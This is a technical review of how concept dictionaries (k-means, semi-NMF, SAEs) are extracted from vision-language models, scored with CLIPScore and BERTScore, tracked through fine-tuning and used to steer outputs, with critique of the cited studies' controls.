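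Brzozowski and Chung turn both rules into distances between whole dictionaries by averaging 1 − S over the matched pairs. The nearest-match distance is never larger than the one-to-one distance. They note that earlier researchers found the two distances to be close for SAEs, because one-to-one matching paired most concepts with their nearest neighbour. A small distance is evidence of agreement only if the two runs were initialised differently. Brzozowski and Chung attribute the apparent agreement between runs of the archetypal SAE to their identical starting dictionaries.

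The shared mean raises all similarities between centroids, but it may do little harm to the ranking that nearest matching relies on. *The Butterfly Effect of Language-Specific Components in Multilingual Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a similar case in translation, where all items in one language share an offset. The nearest vector to an English item was still its counterpart in another language 97% of the time in InternVL3.5-14B and 96% in Qwen3-VL-8B. Removing the offset mainly lowered the similarity between unrelated items. One-to-one matching may be more sensitive to the size of the similarities because it adds them up.

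Cosine similarity works between a model and its fine-tuned version because fine-tuning starts from the original model and keeps roughly the same coordinates. It fails between unrelated models. Xing and colleagues found similarities near zero between the emotion vectors of Ministral-3 and Qwen3-VL. They then ran ordinary ImageNet photographs through both models and used the results to fit a transformation from one model's vectors to the other's. With this transformation, the similarity for matching emotions averaged 0.47, and one fitted on neutral faces raised the average to 0.70. Comparing "dog" concepts across two unrelated models requires a similar transformation, or a comparison through words or shared images instead.

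## How well the concepts describe new images

Distinct word lists are of little use if they fit only the photographs in Z. In 2024, Parekh and colleagues therefore tested their dictionaries on COCO's test photographs, which had played no part in building them. The test has four steps:

1. Let the model caption the photograph, and take the vector that predicts the target token.
2. Compute the dictionary's activations for this vector.
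3. Choose the concept with the largest activation in absolute value.
4. Compare up to ten of that concept's grounding words with the photograph, and with the captions people wrote for it.

For example, k-means with two centroids assigns the dark grey puppy (10, 3, 2) to the black-dog cluster, whose top words are "dog" and "black". The test then measures how well those two words fit the puppy's picture. "Dog" fits and "black" nearly does, but neither describes the puppy's age.

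Parekh and colleagues use CLIPScore to compare the words with the picture and BERTScore to compare them with the captions.

### CLIPScore

CLIP's training gives a picture and its caption similar vectors. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, turned this similarity into a score for captions:

CLIPScore = 2.5 × max(cos(c, v), 0)

Here *v* is the image's vector and *c* is the text's. In CoX-LMM, the text is the list of grounding words, separated by commas. Hessel and colleagues found that the cosines usually lie between about 0 and 0.4, so the factor of 2.5 scales them to about 0 to 1. A score of 0.6 means a cosine of 0.24, not that 60% of the words are right.

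CLIPScore is good at catching captions that are clearly wrong. Of two human-written captions, one of them wrong for the picture, it gave the correct one a higher score 99.3% of the time. When the error was a single swapped noun, such as "bicycle" for "motorcycle", it still scored the correct caption higher 87.2% of the time. But when both captions were correct, its ranking matched people's preference only 56.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The last result matters most for comparing k-means with semi-NMF, because both mostly produce words related to the picture.

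Later studies describe similar weaknesses. According to *Evaluating Image Caption via Cycle-consistent Text-to-Image Generation* (2025), CLIPScore rejects irrelevant captions but can confuse the number and position of dogs. *When Cultures Meet* (2025) warns that the metric often fails to detect when a caption gives an attribute to the wrong object. If a white dog lies on a black sofa, "black" may therefore score well in a list meant to describe the dog. *RA-ClipScore* (2026) traces part of the problem to CLIP's training, which makes descriptions compete, so a dominant attribute can suppress others that are also present.

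Scores for different target tokens aren't directly comparable either. *Extract Free Dense Misalignment from CLIP* (2024) reports that correct captions made mostly of common words, such as "man" and "car", tend to get low scores. A lower score for "car" than for "bear" may therefore be due more to CLIP than to differences between the two dictionaries.

### BERTScore and the invented phrases

Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, compare two sentences token by token. A language model, RoBERTa-large for English, gives each token a vector that depends on the rest of its sentence. Each token is then matched with the most similar token in the other sentence:

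- Precision P is the average best similarity over the tokens of the sentence under test.
- Recall R is the average best similarity over the tokens of the human caption.
- F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Suppose the phrase is "black dog" and the caption is "dark dog outside". If "black" and "dark" have a similarity of 0.8, "dog" has a similarity of 1 with itself, and the highest similarity between "outside" and either word in the phrase is 0.3, then P is 0.9, R is 0.7 and F1 is 0.79. T-Overlap would not count "black" and "dark" as a match.

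Raw scores from RoBERTa are hard to interpret because good and bad sentences score nearly the same, according to the official software's *BERTScore* page on PyPI. Zhang and colleagues therefore compute the average score *b* of random sentence pairs and rescale each score to (F1 − b)/(1 − b). Parekh and colleagues don't mention this step, but their scores of about 0.2 to 0.5 suggest that they used it.

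Parekh and colleagues found that comparing lists of words directly with captions was unreliable, so they had Llama-3-8B, a 2024 language model, write three phrases that each contain the listed words. The concept's score was the highest score between any of these phrases and the photograph's captions.

Llama can add things that no concept contained. In one example, it received "brown, black, large, fluffy, cat" and wrote about a black cat asleep on a brown couch. If the photograph happens to show a couch, Llama's guess can raise the concept's score. A wrong guess may not lower the score, because only the best match counts. The step is also slow. Scoring 500 pairs of photographs and word lists took about 150 minutes, compared with 5 for CLIPScore, so Parekh and colleagues used only CLIPScore for their larger set of 30 nouns.

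### What the methods compete against

Since even unrelated words get a CLIPScore of about 0.5, the scores need reference points. Parekh and colleagues use four:

- **Random words** replace each semi-NMF concept's list with an equally long one, which they get by decoding a randomly chosen token vector and applying the usual filter.
- **Noise images** replace the photographs used to build the dictionary with random pixels. Everything else stays the same.
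- **Simple** uses the 20 longest vectors in Z as concepts and assigns a new photograph to the nearest one.
- **Human captions** replace the grounding words and serve as a ceiling.

In the toy example, Simple with two concepts would keep the black puppy and the black dog, because their vectors are the longest. The plain dog is closer to the black dog, so its description would be "dog" and "black". The colour is wrong, but the description may well still get a high CLIPScore because the animal is right.

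The human captions probably set the ceiling a little too high for a word list. CLIP learned from captions, so a sentence may score better than the same information written as a comma-separated list. Reducing the human captions to their nouns and adjectives would make the ceiling fairer.

### Scores on DePALM

The first column of scores is an average over 30 nouns.

| | CLIPScore, 30 nouns | CLIPScore, "dog" | BERTScore, "dog" |
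|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 0.516 | 0.519 | 0.201 |
| Noise images | 0.521 | 0.425 | 0.306 |
| PCA | 0.547 | 0.559 | 0.353 |
| Simple | 0.626 | 0.546 | 0.346 |
| Semi-NMF | 0.631 | 0.610 | 0.405 |
| K-means | 0.637 | 0.599 | 0.398 |
| Human captions | 0.763 | 0.783 | 0.511 |

On the 30 nouns, k-means scores 49% of the way from random words to human captions, semi-NMF 47%, Simple (which uses 20 unusually long vectors as its concepts) 45% and PCA 13%. The concepts clearly carry over to new photographs, but the choice between k-means, semi-NMF and Simple makes little difference.

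"Dog" is an unrepresentative example. Semi-NMF scores highest of any method on "dog" and Simple is barely better than random words, but on "bus" Simple beats semi-NMF by 0.667 to 0.634. Anyone who looked only at "dog" would overestimate how much the factorisation contributes.

Parekh and colleagues ran t-tests on both scores for eight target tokens, which gives 16 comparisons between semi-NMF and each alternative:

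| Semi-NMF against | Semi-NMF significantly better | No significant difference | Alternative significantly better |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 14 | 2 | 0 |
| K-means | 2 | 12 | 2 |
| Simple | 4 | 8 | 4 |

Semi-NMF beat k-means on both scores for "cat". K-means won on CLIPScore for "cake" and on BERTScore for "car".

These tests are less sensitive than they could be, because they treat the two methods' scores as independent although both come from the same photographs. Some photographs probably score high with almost any words about dogs, and a paired test would remove that variation. With the unpaired test, the two methods' CLIPScores for "dog" must differ by about 0.018 to count as significantly different, and they differed by 0.011. A paired test might find more significant differences, but they wouldn't all favour semi-NMF, since k-means has the higher CLIPScore for five of the eight words.

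A BERTScore above that of random words is weak evidence that a concept fits the picture, because a dictionary built from noise images also beats random words. Averaged over the eight words, noise images scored 0.33, compared with 0.21 for random words and 0.40 for k-means. For "cake", the noise dictionary scored 0.366, while semi-NMF and k-means both scored 0.334, and its lead over semi-NMF is statistically significant. Noise images may score well because their vectors still favour words that are common in captions, which Llama then turns into ordinary descriptions of photographs.

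### How much of the score is just "dog"

Scoring above random words shows that a list of words is related to dogs, but not that it suits one dog better than another. For example, if every test photograph got the same words, "dog", "puppy" and "pet", they would fit nearly all the pictures and probably score well above random words, but they would provide no information about any particular dog. None of the four reference points rules this out.

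The problem affects the methods unequally. The lists from k-means and Simple probably include many words that suit any dog, and these raise their scores. PCA removes what all dogs share, so its CLIPScore may be low partly because the word "dog" is missing, as well as because of the sign problem. Semi-NMF's score probably depends less on such general words, because its lists have few words in common. This is an advantage of semi-NMF that the averages don't show.

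A simple control would separate the two parts of the score. It would score each photograph with the words chosen for another test photograph of a dog, then subtract the result from the original score. The difference is the part that depends on the individual picture. When Hessel and colleagues ran a similar control by shuffling the pictures in a clip art test, accuracy fell almost to chance. Parekh and colleagues' saved word lists would be enough to run the control on the dog photographs, without new access to DePALM.

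It would also help to decode the photograph's own vector and score the resulting words. That score would show how much information the unembedding matrix can recover without a dictionary, and so how much is lost by describing the photograph with one of only 20 concepts.

### Scoring only one concept

Parekh and colleagues score only the strongest concept for each photograph because k-means and Simple assign just one. This makes the word lists comparable but disadvantages methods that combine concepts.

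With the dictionary of dog, black and puppy, the dark grey puppy has semi-NMF activations of 9.5, 2.5 and 1.5. The strongest concept is "dog", so the test would ignore "black" and "puppy", although both are active. K-means represents the whole image with one centroid, so its list includes "black". Semi-NMF would therefore get the worse list even though it describes the image better.

This issue does arise in practice, though real semi-NMF concepts may not split up so neatly. For one test photograph of a dog, the three strongest concepts were about long hair, a small or puppy-like dog, and black and white colouring, but the score counts only one of them. On individual test photographs, Parekh and colleagues judged that semi-NMF gave more varied descriptions than k-means, whose three nearest centroids had largely the same words. That comparison covers only five photographs, which the researchers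 chose and judged themselves.

A fairer test would take the same number of words from each method, but let semi-NMF draw them from several concepts in proportion to each concept's activation. If semi-NMF describes photographs more fully, it should then score higher than k-means.

### LLaVA and other image encoders

The comparison on LLaVA covers only "dog", "bus", "train" and "cat", and leaves out k-means and PCA. Averaged over these four words, semi-NMF has a CLIPScore of 0.612 and Simple 0.611, compared with 0.525 for random words and 0.760 for human captions. Simple has the higher BERTScore for three of the four. Parekh and colleagues consider these results consistent with DePALM's, and they are, in that semi-NMF and Simple describe new photographs about equally well on both models. Results for multi-token terms on DePALM are similar. Simple scores 0.664 on "traffic light" and semi-NMF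 0.634, and the two are practically tied on "cell phone" and "stop sign".

DePALM uses a CLIP encoder and CLIPScore uses a smaller CLIP model, so the concepts might score well only because the two models represent images in similar ways. Parekh and colleagues checked this with two other versions of DePALM. One uses an encoder trained to classify ImageNet photographs, and the other uses a masked autoencoder, which was trained to fill in hidden parts of images without any text.

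| CLIPScore of semi-NMF | CLIP encoder | ImageNet encoder | Masked autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.610 | 0.611 | 0.602 |
| Bus | 0.634 | 0.644 | 0.627 |
| Train | 0.646 | 0.617 | 0.618 |
| Cat | 0.627 | 0.628 | 0.629 |

Only "train" drops noticeably, so the shared use of CLIP explains little of the result. Many of the concepts were also similar across the three versions. Parekh and colleagues infer that the language model plays a large part in forming them, which is plausible because all three versions use the same OPT-6.7B. However, if CLIP doesn't distinguish whether "black" describes the dog or the sofa, CLIPScore will have that flaw whichever encoder DePALM uses.

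### The effect of dictionary size and layer

The number of concepts has little effect on CLIPScore for "dog" and "cat", which is a little suspicious because a dictionary of 50 concepts should be able to describe a photograph much more specifically than one of 10. The score may not reflect the extra detail.

Parekh and colleagues used a different test to choose the layer. They compared each semi-NMF concept's words with its own five most activating images, which come from Z, and averaged the CLIPScores over all concepts at every layer of OPT-6.7B for "dog" and "cat". In early layers, the words fit the images no better than random words did. The scores rose noticeably around layers 20 to 25 of 32.

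In similar comparisons at layer 31, the large majority of individual concepts fit their own top images better than random words did, on both CLIPScore and BERTScore. The agreement therefore isn't due to a few good concepts.

The top images already form sensible groups in earlier layers, so the difference between layers may be mainly in how well W_U can decode the vectors. Scoring the same concepts with a tuned lens would show how much of the failure in early layers comes from the decoding. The result covers only two animals in one model, and there is no reason to expect the same layer numbers in a model of a different depth.

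### Is semi-NMF the best balance?

Semi-NMF is preferable to k-means almost entirely because its concepts are more distinct. On the 30 nouns, k-means fits very slightly better, but its Overlap is almost three times as high.

I still think semi-NMF is the right choice for someone who wants to read a dictionary. Twenty lists that mostly repeat each other are tedious and easy to misread, and semi-NMF avoids this with no measurable loss of fit. Subtracting the mean from the k-means centroids might weaken the case for semi-NMF, but it would also remove words like "dog" and could lower the centroids' CLIPScore. Shared words can improve CLIPScore while worsening Overlap, so both scores have to come from the same version of the lists.

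The balance also leaves out stability, since Parekh and colleagues didn't test whether semi-NMF finds the same concepts from different starting points. If k-means were much more stable in the residual stream, a researcher might reasonably accept some repetition in its word lists.

### Tests since 2024

These scores come from models built on OPT-6.7B and Vicuna-7B and may not hold for the vision-language models of late 2026. Few comparable results existed at first. In 2025, Khayatan and colleagues still named CoX-LMM as the only earlier work to apply this kind of concept extraction to vision-language models.

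The 2026 study *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models*, which examines SAE concepts in LLaVA-NeXT-8B, comes close to such a test, but its model is also from 2024. The study ranks each description against the others on its own concept's images. This is stricter than comparing it with random words, because a description that would suit every concept gets no advantage. A similar test for "dog" would check whether the words of a photograph's strongest concept fit it better than the words of the other 19 concepts. But the study uses the same images to write the descriptions and to check them, so it doesn't test new photographs.

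Scoring with both CLIP and ALIGN is a useful safeguard, but only if both models can tell the options apart, and their scores can differ greatly. When the researchers compared images with six broad categories such as colour and scene, CLIP's average scores for the correct category ranged from 5% to 39%. ALIGN's were all between 16.5% and 17%, about what an even split among six categories would give.

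For concepts found in text, the researchers also had a language model read randomly chosen sentences and predict which ones contained the concept. The model's detection score was 0.78. The same test would work for an image concept such as "dog". A current vision-language model could be given the concept's words and a mix of test photographs, then predict which photographs have high activations and which have none. Unlike CLIPScore on the strongest concept, this test would also penalise a "black dog" concept that is inactive on half of the black dogs.

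## Following concepts through fine-tuning and using them to steer

The tests so far compare a concept's words with photographs and captions without changing the model. Khayatan and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA to see how its concepts change, and added differences between concepts to its vectors to see how its output changes.

### Fine-tuning on places, colours and sentiments

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller, more specialised set of examples. Khayatan and colleagues made three new versions of LLaVA from captions in Visual Genome, a public collection of photographs with many short descriptions. They picked the captions by keyword:

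| Version | Captions | Some of the keywords |
|---|---|---|
| Places | About 27,000 | beach, street, restaurant |
| Colours | About 21,000 | red, beige, coral |
| Sentiments | About 5,000 | happy, lonely, smile |

They trained with LoRA, a method that learns small corrections to the weight matrices and needs far fewer computing resources than retraining all the weights. They then ran the original model and each fine-tuned version on the same COCO photographs and extracted 20 k-means concepts per target token from each model.

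Every photograph *m* now has two vectors, a_m from the original model and b_m from the fine-tuned one. They can differ because the weights have changed and because the fine-tuned model may write different words before the target token, such as "a street with a bus" instead of "a red bus". Giving both models the same caption as input would separate the two effects.

The sentiment version had less than a quarter as many captions as the colour version, and its keywords included some only loosely related to sentiment, such as "identity" and "memory". Differences between the three versions may therefore come as much from the amount and quality of the data as from the subject.

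### Refined and replaced concepts

To see what became of a concept, Khayatan and colleagues looked for its nearest match in the new dictionary by cosine similarity and computed the T-Overlap of the two word lists. These are four of the pairs they print for the version that focuses on places:

| Original concept | Nearest concept after fine-tuning | Printed words in common |
|---|---|---|
| view, city, black, street | building, tall, city, street | 2 of 4 |
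| photograph, slice, plate, hand | plate, table, piece, restaurant | 1 of 4 |
| beautiful, child, photograph, picture | red, shadow, sand, beach | 0 of 4 |
| large, shot, middle, photograph | zoo, bunch, green, forest | 0 of 4 |

They describe concepts like the first two as refined. The city street concept is still about a city street but now includes more about its buildings, and the concept of a slice of food on a plate has gained a table and a restaurant. Concepts like the last two have changed completely. Some new "bus" concepts also include words that were not keywords, such as "district" and "crossing", so the fine-tuning affected more than the words used to select the captions.

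A low T-Overlap doesn't mean that the old concept turned into the new one. Every old concept is matched to its nearest new one, however distant, so "beautiful, child, photograph" may have no counterpart among the 20 new concepts. K-means can also lose a concept without any fine-tuning if it starts from different centroids. Clustering the original vectors a second time and matching the two results would show how many concepts seem to be replaced when the model hasn't changed.

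Khayatan and colleagues also followed the "dog" concepts during training in a smaller captioning model of the same type as DePALM. The concepts grew steadily less similar to the originals, measured by both cosine similarity and shared words. The two hot dog concepts drifted less than the others, probably because "dog" is so likely to follow "hot" that training on places or colours does little to change the vector there.

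### Concept shift vectors

The next experiment tries to get from an old concept to a new one by addition. If A_k is the set of images in cluster *k* of the original model, the concept shift vector is their average change:

Δ_k = average of (b_m − a_m) over all images *m* in A_k

The shifted concept is the old one plus this vector, multiplied by a strength α that is normally 1:

u_k(shifted) = u_k(original) + α Δ_k

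Khayatan and colleagues then paired shifted and fine-tuned concepts one to one and compared their words. For most concepts, the shifted version shared more words with the fine-tuned concept than the original did, which they describe as partial recovery. They also report cosine similarities for five concepts in the smaller model. The similarity to the fine-tuned concept was 0.60 to 0.72 for the originals and 0.90 to 0.99 for the shifted versions.

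These numbers are less surprising given how the shifted concept is computed. A k-means centroid is the average of a_m over its cluster. Adding the average of b_m − a_m, with α = 1, gives exactly the average of the fine-tuned model's vectors b_m over the same images, so computing the shifted concept requires those vectors. The experiment measures whether images that clustered together before fine-tuning still do so afterwards.

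The toy photographs illustrate both outcomes. With two clusters, the centroid for black dogs is (10, 4, 1). Suppose fine-tuning on colours doubles every "black" coordinate. Both black dogs move by (0, 4, 0), and the shifted concept, (10, 8, 1), is exactly the new centroid. Suppose instead that fine-tuning on ages raises the "puppy" coordinate of the two young dogs from 2 to 8. The black puppy moves by (0, 0, 6) and the adult black dog doesn't move, so the shifted concept is (10, 4, 4). But k-means now divides the photographs by age, with centroids at (10, 2, 0) and (10, 2, 8), and neither matches the shifted concept well.

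This also explains which concepts recover well. For each cluster, Khayatan and colleagues measured the consistency of the shift as the average cosine similarity between the individual changes and Δ_k. Across the concepts for "dog", "person", "bus" and "car", consistency correlated with recovery:

| Version | Correlation | Share of variance in recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Places | 0.58 | 34% |
| Colours | 0.65 | 42% |
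| Sentiments | 0.45 | 20% |

Photographs tend to stay in one cluster if they move in the same direction and to spread over several if they move apart. The correlations are clearly not due to chance, but most of the variation in recovery has other causes.

Khayatan and colleagues checked three settings on the smaller model, not on LLaVA:

- **Shift size.** They tried values of α from 0 to 2. The best value was 1 for colours and sentiments and close to 1 for places, as one would expect if α = 1 gives the photographs' actual new average.
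- **Number of concepts.** Values of K from 5 to 60 made little difference.
- **Layer.** The advantage of shifted over original concepts was larger in deeper layers. Since recovery here means shared words, and words decode poorly in early layers, this may say more about W_U than about the shifts. Cosine similarity would be a better measure there.

### How shared words affect these scores

These scores include the words that k-means concepts for the same target token share anyway, on average 38% to 55% in LLaVA. Suppose a share *s* of every list consists of the same common words, and *r* is the overlap among the remaining, distinctive words. Then

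T-Overlap = s + (1 − s) r

With *s* at 45%, a concept whose distinctive words have all changed still has a T-Overlap of 45%, and a T-Overlap of 60% means only 27% overlap among the distinctive words. The background therefore makes the changes from fine-tuning look smaller than they were, and it could make a replaced concept look like a refined one.

The same background of common words also shrinks the apparent benefit of the shift vectors. If the shift raised the overlap of distinctive words from 20% to 50%, T-Overlap would rise from 56% to 72.5%, a gain of 16.5 points instead of 30. As long as the common words stay the same, T-Overlap rises only if the overlap of distinctive words does.

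Fine-tuning can also change the common words, which is a bigger problem. If the version that focuses on places raises "street" and "building" for every photograph of a bus, then every shifted "bus" concept shares more words with every fine-tuned one, including those it is otherwise unrelated to. Two controls would catch this. One compares each shifted concept with the 19 fine-tuned concepts that are not its match. The other adds the average change over all photographs to every concept, to test whether the separate vectors Δ_k do better than that average.

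Khayatan and colleagues drop frequent words when they display concepts, but their formula for T-Overlap doesn't include this filter. If they did apply it before scoring, the background would be much smaller. The public code should show whether they did.

### Steering with the difference between two centroids

Steering alters a model's output by adding a vector to its residual stream while it runs, without changing its weights. Khayatan and colleagues do this at two levels. The coarse version uses a single overall vector, the average activation on target examples minus the average activation on ordinary ones. The concept-level version uses the difference between two k-means centroids to turn one concept into another.

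Most pairs of centroids don't correspond to a useful change, so the researchers try each difference vector on the model and keep those that raise a few answers much more than others. One such vector changed 181 of LLaVA's 204 "yes" answers to "no" on a set of image questions. Accuracy on questions about numbers and on other questions fell by less than one point. Other vectors raised two answers together, such as "yellow" and "orange" or "3" and "4", which suggests some clusters cover more than one answer.

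They also computed vectors for chosen pairs of answers and tested them on about 5,000 questions. In the table, open questions are those that need neither "yes" or "no" nor a number:

| Model | Change | Old answer | New answer | Accuracy on open questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | yes to no | −828 | +828 | 71% to 69% |
| LLaVA | white to black | −98 | +441 | 71% to 58% |
| Qwen2-VL | yes to no | −900 | +901 | 75% to 41% |
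| Qwen2-VL | white to black | −92 | +176 | 75% to 68% |
| Idefics2 | yes to no | −906 | +907 | 74% to 62% |
| Idefics2 | white to black | −95 | +396 | 74% to 64% |

The vectors have strong effects but are often imprecise. LLaVA gave 441 more "black" answers but only 98 fewer "white" ones, so about 340 of the new "black" answers replaced answers other than "white". In Qwen2-VL, the vector from "yes" to "no" raised the number of yes-or-no answers from 1,861 to 3,034. Khayatan and colleagues describe the effect on other types of answer as slight, which is fair for LLaVA's change from "yes" to "no" but not for these two cases.

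Steering LLaVA's answers worked best at the last layer. No attention or MLP step follows it, so apart from normalisation, adding *s* just adds W_U s to the word scores. Turning "white" into "black" at this layer is therefore close to editing the scores by hand, and it reveals little more than the vocabulary logits already did. The results from layer 23 of Qwen2-VL and layer 25 of Idefics2 are more informative because the remaining layers process the change. The caption experiments are more informative for the same reason, since they worked best at layer 20 of LLaVA's 32.

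Fifty examples were enough for steering to have a clear effect, and the benefit levelled off at around 500. Raising the steering strength α well above 1 to change the style of captions sharply reduced quality, and the model sometimes just repeated one or two words.

### Making captions gender-neutral

The most direct comparison between the two levels of steering uses captions containing words such as "man" and "girl". Khayatan and colleagues paired each of their five concepts for gendered words with the nearest of the five for neutral words and used the difference between the two centroids as the steering vector for that pair.

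LLaVA wrote 794 captions with gendered words. Concept-level steering made 632 of them (80%) neutral, while steering with one global vector made 232 (29%) neutral. The gains on Idefics2 and Qwen2-VL were smaller.

Several vectors plausibly work better than one, because a single vector has to turn "man", "woman", "boy" and "girl" into the same average neutral person. But the two methods may also differ in when they act. With concept-level steering, the researchers choose the vector according to the kind of word the model is about to generate, so that only gendered concepts change. Part of the advantage could come from this rule, so a fairer comparison would apply the global vector only at the same moments.

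There is also no score for the quality of the neutral captions, and three printed examples give some reason for concern. The original captions mention a red jacket, pyjamas, and a white and blue shirt. After concept-level steering, they mention a skier, a child and a tennis player, but none of the clothing. With the global vector, the jacket and pyjamas remain, but only the skier's caption is neutral. Three examples can't establish a pattern, but a count of neutral captions would miss this loss of detail. A researcher could check how many of the other objects and attributes remain.

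Even so, changing a caption is stronger evidence than finding matching words in a list. A concept's words come only from applying the unembedding matrix to its vector. If adding the difference between two centroids at layer 20 replaces "boy" with "child" and the rest of the sentence still makes sense, the later layers must respond to that direction in roughly the expected way.

Khayatan and colleagues didn't steer with PCA or semi-NMF, so their steering results don't show that k-means finds better concepts than those methods. In the toy example, all three methods can give the same direction for "black", so at equal length they would steer identically. With real vectors the directions would differ, and a comparison would show which method changes the intended words with the least damage to the rest of the output.

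### A separate vector for every input

A global vector treats all inputs alike, and centroid differences treat all inputs in a cluster alike. Parekh, Khayatan and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Steer*, go one step further and compute a vector for each input. Their method, L2S, works as follows:

1. For each training question, add an ending that shows the desired behaviour and, separately, one that shows the undesired behaviour.
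2. Record the residual-stream vector at the last token in both cases and subtract the second from the first.
3. Train a small network to predict this difference from the model's vector for the question alone.
4. For a new question, add the predicted vector at every generated word.

The third step is needed because nobody knows the right endings for a new question in advance. The network has two layers and a hidden width of 100, so it adds almost no computation when the model runs.

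The researchers tested L2S on LLaVA-1.5 with images that ask for harmful instructions or for legal, financial or medical advice, and with questions about whether an object is in a picture:

| | No steering | Random vector | One average vector | L2S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe responses (lower is better) | 0.276 | 0.183 | 0.161 | 0.082 |
| Advice questions referred to an expert | 25.0% | 22.4% | 32.9% | 39.5% |
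| Response quality, from 0 to 9 | 6.92 | 6.36 | 6.61 | 6.56 |
| Correct answers about objects, hardest set | 77.0% | 71.2% | 76.2% | 79.2% |

A random vector of the same length as the steering vector cut unsafe responses by a third. Any steering experiment needs this control, because simply disturbing the model can look like successful steering.

The advantage of L2S depends on how varied the desired behaviour is. An average vector built only from refusals had an unsafe score of 0.089, nearly as good as L2S, but it referred fewer people to experts. The advice percentages are consistent with a test set of 76 questions, which would make L2S's lead over the average vector in the table only five responses. The results on objects are more convincing because L2S did better than no steering on all three sets of questions. The average vector slightly reduced accuracy there, probably because a vector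 that helps with one imagined object, such as a chair, is unlikely to help with another, such as a dog.

Parekh and colleagues compare L2S with averages over all training inputs but not with differences between concepts, so it's unclear how much of the gain a few clusters would have achieved. Clustering the training vectors from the second step into, say, 20 groups and steering with the centroids would test this. A person could also inspect the 20 centroids, whereas L2S produces a new vector for every question.

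### Tracking fine-tuning with sparse autoencoders

Khayatan and colleagues follow one word at a time through a fairly mild change. In *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning*, Naghashyar, Batra and colleagues (2026) examine what changes throughout a language model when it learns to use images. They compare the text-only Llama-3.1-8B with LLaVA-MORE, a vision-language model built on Llama.

The researchers start with SAEs that others had trained on the text model and continue training them on LLaVA-MORE's vectors from 50,000 questions about images. Because each new dictionary starts as a copy of the old one, the same column in both should represent versions of the same concept, so no matching rule is necessary. The researchers then keep the columns whose directions are among the quarter that changed most and that are active when the model answers questions about images. About 5% of more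 than a million concepts qualify.

The filter is useful for choosing candidates to test, but this 5% doesn't measure how much the model changed, because a quarter of the columns will always be "the quarter that changed most", even if training barely moved any of them.

Among these candidates, the researchers looked for concepts that are more active on questions with words such as "left" and "behind", and that stay active when a neutral request replaces the question. They then tested the concepts by removal. If *v* is a concept's direction with length 1 and *y* is a vector in the residual stream, the operation is

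y ← y − (y · v) v

Removing *v* = (0, 1, 0) from the black dog in the toy example, (10, 4, 0), gives the plain dog, (10, 0, 0). In LLaVA-MORE, removing any one of six spatial concepts lowered accuracy by 8 to 16 points on the questions where that concept had been most active. These drops therefore apply to one relation, such as "above", and not to spatial reasoning as a whole. Accuracy on general questions fell by less than one point, and removing random concepts had little effect.

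In August 2026, Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues extended the work to PaliGemma 2 and InternVL3.5-2B in *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control*. Removing top spatial concepts lowered spatial accuracy by an average of 10 to 15 points in all three models. They also tested whether the comparison with the text model was useful. In PaliGemma 2, removing concepts chosen only by how often they were active on spatial questions lowered spatial accuracy by 15 points and general accuracy by 26. When concepts were chosen with all the filters, the drops were 12.3 and 0.1 points. In LLaVA-MORE, removing the ten top spatial concepts from an SAE trained from random starting weights had no effect.

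To find out when these concepts become important, Batra and colleagues removed the same ten from an earlier version of PaliGemma 2, before its final training on instructions. The average drop was about 3 points, compared with 12 in the final version. Selection probably explains some of this difference, because they had picked the ten for their large effects in the final version. Picking ten concepts in the earlier version and testing them in the final one would show how much selection contributed.

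Batra and colleagues also used the concepts for steering. Adding a difference of average vectors at one layer raised PaliGemma 2's accuracy on ten spatial relations by 9.0 points. Adding such differences at several layers raised it by 10.8 points, and including the SAE concept's direction brought the gain to 12.6. Most of the gain thus came from differences of averages, the same kind of vector that Khayatan and colleagues get from two centroids. The last 1.8 points could come from the concept itself or just from stronger steering. Replacing the concept's direction with a random one of the same length would help to distinguish these explanations.
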